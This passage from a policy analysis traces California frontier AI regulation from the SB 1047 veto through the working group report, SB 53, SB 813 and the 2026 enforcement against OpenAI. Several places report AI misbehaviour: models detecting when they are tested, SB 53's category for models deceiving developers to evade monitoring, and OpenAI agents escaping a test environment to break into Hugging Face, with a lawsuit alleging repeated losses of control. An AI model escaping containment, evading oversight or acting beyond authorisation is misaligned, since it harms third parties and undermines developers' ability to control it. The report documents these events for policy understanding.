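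| Cost: training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Good methods exist, but outsiders need information from the computing provider | R1 could fall below a fixed limit, because it needed less compute for its level of performance |
| Model: risk test results | After training | Experts disagree on which tests to trust, but outsiders can repeat them | Anyone can test the published weights |
| Impact: number of users | After release | Difficult when many companies host copies | DeepSeek cannot count everyone who runs R1, so hosts would have to report |

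The group concludes that generic company-size thresholds are generally undesirable because they can miss a small developer with a dangerous model and catch a huge company that is only experimenting with AI. The group also advises against using training compute alone, since compute is a poor guide to risk, algorithms keep getting more efficient, and developers increasingly improve a model's answers by using more compute when people run it. At most, compute could serve as an inexpensive first filter to find models that need a closer look. The group considers thresholds based on risk tests and impact promising but not yet practical, and it wants regulators to be able to replace a threshold's measure as well as adjust its value.

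This supports Newsom's objection to SB 1047, though the authors describe the bill's threshold as $100 million and leave out its compute requirement. But their point about timing helps explain why the bill used cost. SB 1047 required cybersecurity and a shutdown capability before training began, when no test results or user numbers could exist, so it had to rely on something the developer could estimate in advance.

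Some commenters on the draft thought compute thresholds were necessary, and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. Arnold and colleagues called the thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and recommended combining them with tests of a model's capabilities, which is close to the group's final position.

### What changed after the draft

The most important addition to the final version was new evidence on weapons and loss of control. Bommasani and colleagues write that this evidence had grown in the three months since the draft. They cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Other findings suggested that models can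 often detect when they are being tested, so tests might underestimate the models' danger in real use.

Much of this came from the developers, so it is hard to dismiss as alarmism from outsiders. But it also shows how much the group depended on the companies it wanted others to check.

The authors also strengthened their criticism of compute thresholds and added discussion of AI systems that companies use only internally and of whistleblowers who are not employees. They responded to the Center for Democracy & Technology's concern that forcing companies to publish information may violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They argued that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to report. A company's opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe may not count as an uncontroversial fact.

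### Between Li and the four professors

Li co-led the group, and several of her concerns reappear in the final version of the report. It stresses the benefits of open-weight models for science and competition, warns against burdening startups, and expresses doubt that a model's cost is a good measure of its danger. It treats bias and fake sexual imagery as established harms. But it barely addresses her request for public investment in research, and lists comments about it among the topics outside its scope.

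On the need to act, the group is closer to the letter Russell signed. Like the four professors, the group thinks the state should prepare for catastrophes that have not happened, distrusts purely voluntary promises, and wants to protect whistleblowers. As warnings about self-regulation, the professors cited Boeing and the group cited tobacco and oil. Li's op-ed had not discussed weapons or loss of control, but the report she co-led says the cost of inaction could be "extremely high" if the most worried experts are right.

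The group left the most disputed parts of SB 1047 undecided. It does not propose requiring developers to be able to shut a model down or banning the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. A footnote says that lawmakers may want different rules for a model's original developer and a company that later modifies it, but the group does not say where to draw the line between them. This leaves unresolved Li's strongest complaint, that a developer might have to answer for a product another company had spent millions changing.

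The report also does not say when a developer should pay for harm. It discusses lawsuits mainly as a cost that openness about safety could reduce, and mentions insurance as a way to encourage caution. Arnold and colleagues had told the working group that insurance could not replace clear liability, and that shielding companies from lawsuits was risky while nobody knew how to prevent the worst harms. The final version clarifies that its safe harbor protects researchers, not AI companies, but goes no further on liability.

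Critics of SB 1047 welcomed the omission. *California Reframes AI Regulations*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, says the group "sensibly discarded" liability for developers whose models people use to cause serious damage. That overstates what the group did, since lawmakers could follow every recommendation and still add liability. The article objects that the group still wants to regulate models, rather than how people use them. Regulating use is reasonable for AI in hiring or lending, where a regulator can supervise the business involved, but it works less well against someone who secretly uses a model to build a weapon.

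The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI disclosure laws, raised a different concern in its *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its adviser Steve Wimmer called the report a positive step but said the "true test" was turning it into concrete policy. The working group had praised fines for breaking pesticide rules but proposed no penalties for AI developers, so the legislature would have to decide what happened to a company that ignored its duties.

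## What California enacted in SB 53, and the positions since

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law mainly requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks, and it sets no standard for how safe a model has to be.

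*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the law's full text. The law applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047 used the same compute threshold but also required a training cost above $100 million. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

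A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". Under this final text, a hacker who closely supervises a model during a billion-dollar attack seems to fall outside the definition. By contrast, SB 1047 covered attacks on infrastructure in which a model gave a person precise instructions, and the version of SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in July 2025 covered models that assist in a cyberattack.

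### How the law compares with the report

| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 does | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Publish risks and safety measures | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize their risk assessments for each new model | Nothing on training data or on how people use the model |
| Disclose the terms of outside testing | Large developers must say how far outside evaluators were involved | Nothing on the testers' time, access or pay |
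| Protect good-faith researchers | No provision | Missing |
| Consider broader whistleblower protection | Protects employees who work on critical risks | Leaves out contractors and most other staff |
| Set up adverse event reporting | Developers must report critical safety incidents, and the public may | Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| Avoid thresholds based on company size or on compute alone | Combines compute with revenue | Uses company size |
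| Let regulators update thresholds | The Department of Technology recommends changes every year | Only the legislature can make them |

The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it protects model weights and how it manages models it uses only internally. The company chooses the content, so a vague framework is easy to follow. But the law goes further than the report in one respect, by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own published promises. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

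This also closes part of a gap the working group had pointed out, because an employee who reveals a breach of the framework is now reporting lawbreaking. SB 53 also protects reports of a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

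SB 53's whistleblower protections are narrower than SB 1047's were, covering only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

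Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Stolen model weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. This is the only category that requires no harm, and the closest the law comes to the early warning the working group wanted. The incident reports are exempt from public records requests, although the group had generally preferred publication. From 2027 the office must send the governor and legislature an anonymized summary every year.

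The revenue threshold departs from the report's advice, but it does less damage than an exemption for small companies would. A company with little revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must still publish basic facts about it and report incidents, while a large company that trains only small models has no duties. The weakness is that the low-revenue company doesn't have to publish a safety framework or any risk assessment, however dangerous its model is.

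The legislature acknowledged this in the law, writing that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the thresholds by 1 January 2027. It has to consider how early a developer can know it is covered, how simple that is to determine and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria closely match the three questions in the working group's report.

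The working group had proposed no penalties. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek and only from large developers. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The law has no penalty of its own for smaller frontier developers that ignore their duties.

SB 53 revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047, in much the same form. A consortium is to send the legislature a plan by January 2027, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

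### Outside audits and SB 813

In July 2025 the Assembly committee added yearly outside audits to SB 53, citing the working group's advice on third-party evaluation. The audits would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. By September the bill no longer required them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the removal as one of several concessions to opponents, including technology trade groups. Other concessions raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed whistleblower protections for contractors.

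Russell had meanwhile backed another way to bring in outside experts. In April 2025 he signed a letter supporting SB 813 from Fathom (2025), an organization sponsoring the bill. SB 813 would have let private bodies accredited by the Attorney General set safety standards, and developers that chose to follow them would have received some legal protection. Bengio, Hinton and Lessig, his three co-authors on the 2024 letter for SB 1047, signed too. The four had distrusted voluntary promises in 2024. This scheme was also voluntary, but it rewarded companies for accepting standards they had not written themselves.

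Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the legislature changed it considerably. The law, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to develop, by 2028, the requirements for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. The promised legal protection was reduced to a rule that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

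SB 813 only partly enacts one of the working group's main recommendations. It helps companies find a credible auditor, but it does not include the safe harbor the group wanted for independent researchers. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as enacting the recommendation.

### What became of SB 1047's duties and Li's objections

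SB 53 drops most of what made SB 1047 controversial. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, or withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also omits SB 1047's requirements for audits and signed compliance statements, its supervisory board, and its rules for computing clusters. SB 1047 would have required cybersecurity protections before training began, while SB 53 requires large developers to describe their protections and then do what they described. In July 2025 the committee wanted companies to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control, but the final text does not require this disclosure.

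This removes Li's objection to the "kill switch" and most of her objection to liability for other people's misuse. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, states that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. A victim could still sue under existing law.

The new law also settles who has duties when one company modifies another's model, which was Li's best example. A startup that spends $12 million fine-tuning a downloaded model does not become a frontier developer unless it uses more than 10^26 FLOP itself. The original developer must publish its reports when it releases the model, but it has no duty to take reasonable care over what the startup does with it. Li's complaint no longer applies, but only because SB 53 gives neither company a specific duty to make the modified model safe.

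Li's other objections to SB 1047 apply equally to SB 53. The compute threshold is still a rough guide to danger, and the law does not address bias or deepfakes. The support she wanted for public research depends on whether the state funds CalCompute.

### Where Li and Russell converged

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Li, Chayes and Cuéllar said in a joint statement that the law "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" in their report (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). They approved of the law but did not say it fulfills those principles. Their wording is accurate, since the legislature had removed the audits and never added protection for independent researchers. They also said that policy should continue to emphasize scientific review and keeping America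 at the forefront of technology.

In Wiener's press release, Russell urged Newsom to sign the bill. He said that AI could cause catastrophes in the near future and that the law placed "fewer legal requirements on these companies than we do on sandwich shops".

By September 2025, Li and Russell both publicly favored the same law. They agreed that the largest developers should disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents and not punish employees who raise safety concerns. Li's public position had changed more, since she was now welcoming a law about weapons and loss of control, but SB 53 also left out the shutdown and liability provisions she had attacked. Neither statement mentions SB 1047, and support for a disclosure law does not show what either of them thinks about banning the release of dangerous models. Russell's comparison with sandwich shops suggests that he would accept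 much stricter rules.

### The law in 2026

Congress could undo SB 53, because the law does not apply where federal law overrides it. In November 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a bipartisan coalition of other attorneys general opposed a proposal to override state AI laws through a defense bill, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). By October 2026 New York and Illinois had followed California and passed their own laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

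The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can make such complaints only because companies now have to publish their commitments, which is how the working group hoped transparency would work. But enforcement is up to the Attorney General, not private groups.

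SB 53 faced a more serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that Wiener called this a mistake. The agents had evaded control, but the law defines loss of control as reportable only if it kills or injures someone. The July 2025 version had also counted property damage. The category for deceptive models might have applied, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

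OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported on 24 August in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation, and his office announced a subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

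The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the legal grounds as unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The remedies may be one reason, since SB 53 provides only for fines and Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The fines he seeks are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

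A breach of SB 53 could still support a claim in the case under the Unfair Competition Law, which also prohibits "unlawful" practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, failing to follow them would also violate SB 53.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If that is true, SB 53's reporting rules are too narrow to show the public or the state how often developers lose control of their models. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered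 changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

On 10 November 2026, Cuéllar, Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and ten others published *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law. They argue that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

### The predictions of 2024

Russell signed a letter in August 2024 predicting that a veto would look more mistaken within a year. The working group's final report acknowledged the following summer that the evidence of danger had grown. Newsom then signed SB 53, a law on the same subject that left out SB 1047's central duties. His decision shows that he wanted some legislation, but it doesn't show that he regretted the veto.

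The four professors also warned that catastrophic risks could emerge within years and that autonomous agents would add to the danger. The break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence for the warning about agents. Hundreds of agents attacked the company for about two and a half days without anyone instructing them to, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. But the damage was far from catastrophic. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and nothing suggests losses near SB 1047's $500 million threshold.

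SB 1047 probably would not have prevented the attack. Its ban on using dangerous models in-house exempted evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. A shutdown capability helps only once the developer notices a problem. The bill's testing protocol and yearly audits might have helped more, because they could have exposed a weak testing environment beforehand. OpenAI might also have had to report the incident within 72 hours, even though nobody was hurt.

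Li's predictions are harder to check because they concerned a law that never took effect. She expected developers to pull back from open release and universities to lose access to good models. Continued open-weight releases under SB 53 would not prove her wrong about SB 1047, because SB 53 lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on risky releases. SB 53 requires the same reports whether a developer publishes a model's weights or offers the model through an online service, so it gives companies little reason to keep a model closed.

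Experience under SB 53 can answer the narrower question of whether disclosure rules alone discourage open release. Counting new models would be misleading, because companies also open or close their models for commercial reasons and some of the most important open-weight developers are in China. A better test would be to compare what the developers covered by SB 53 released openly before and after January 2026, and ask any that changed course why they did. For universities, the useful measure would be whether researchers can still get models close to the frontier, rather than how many models are available.
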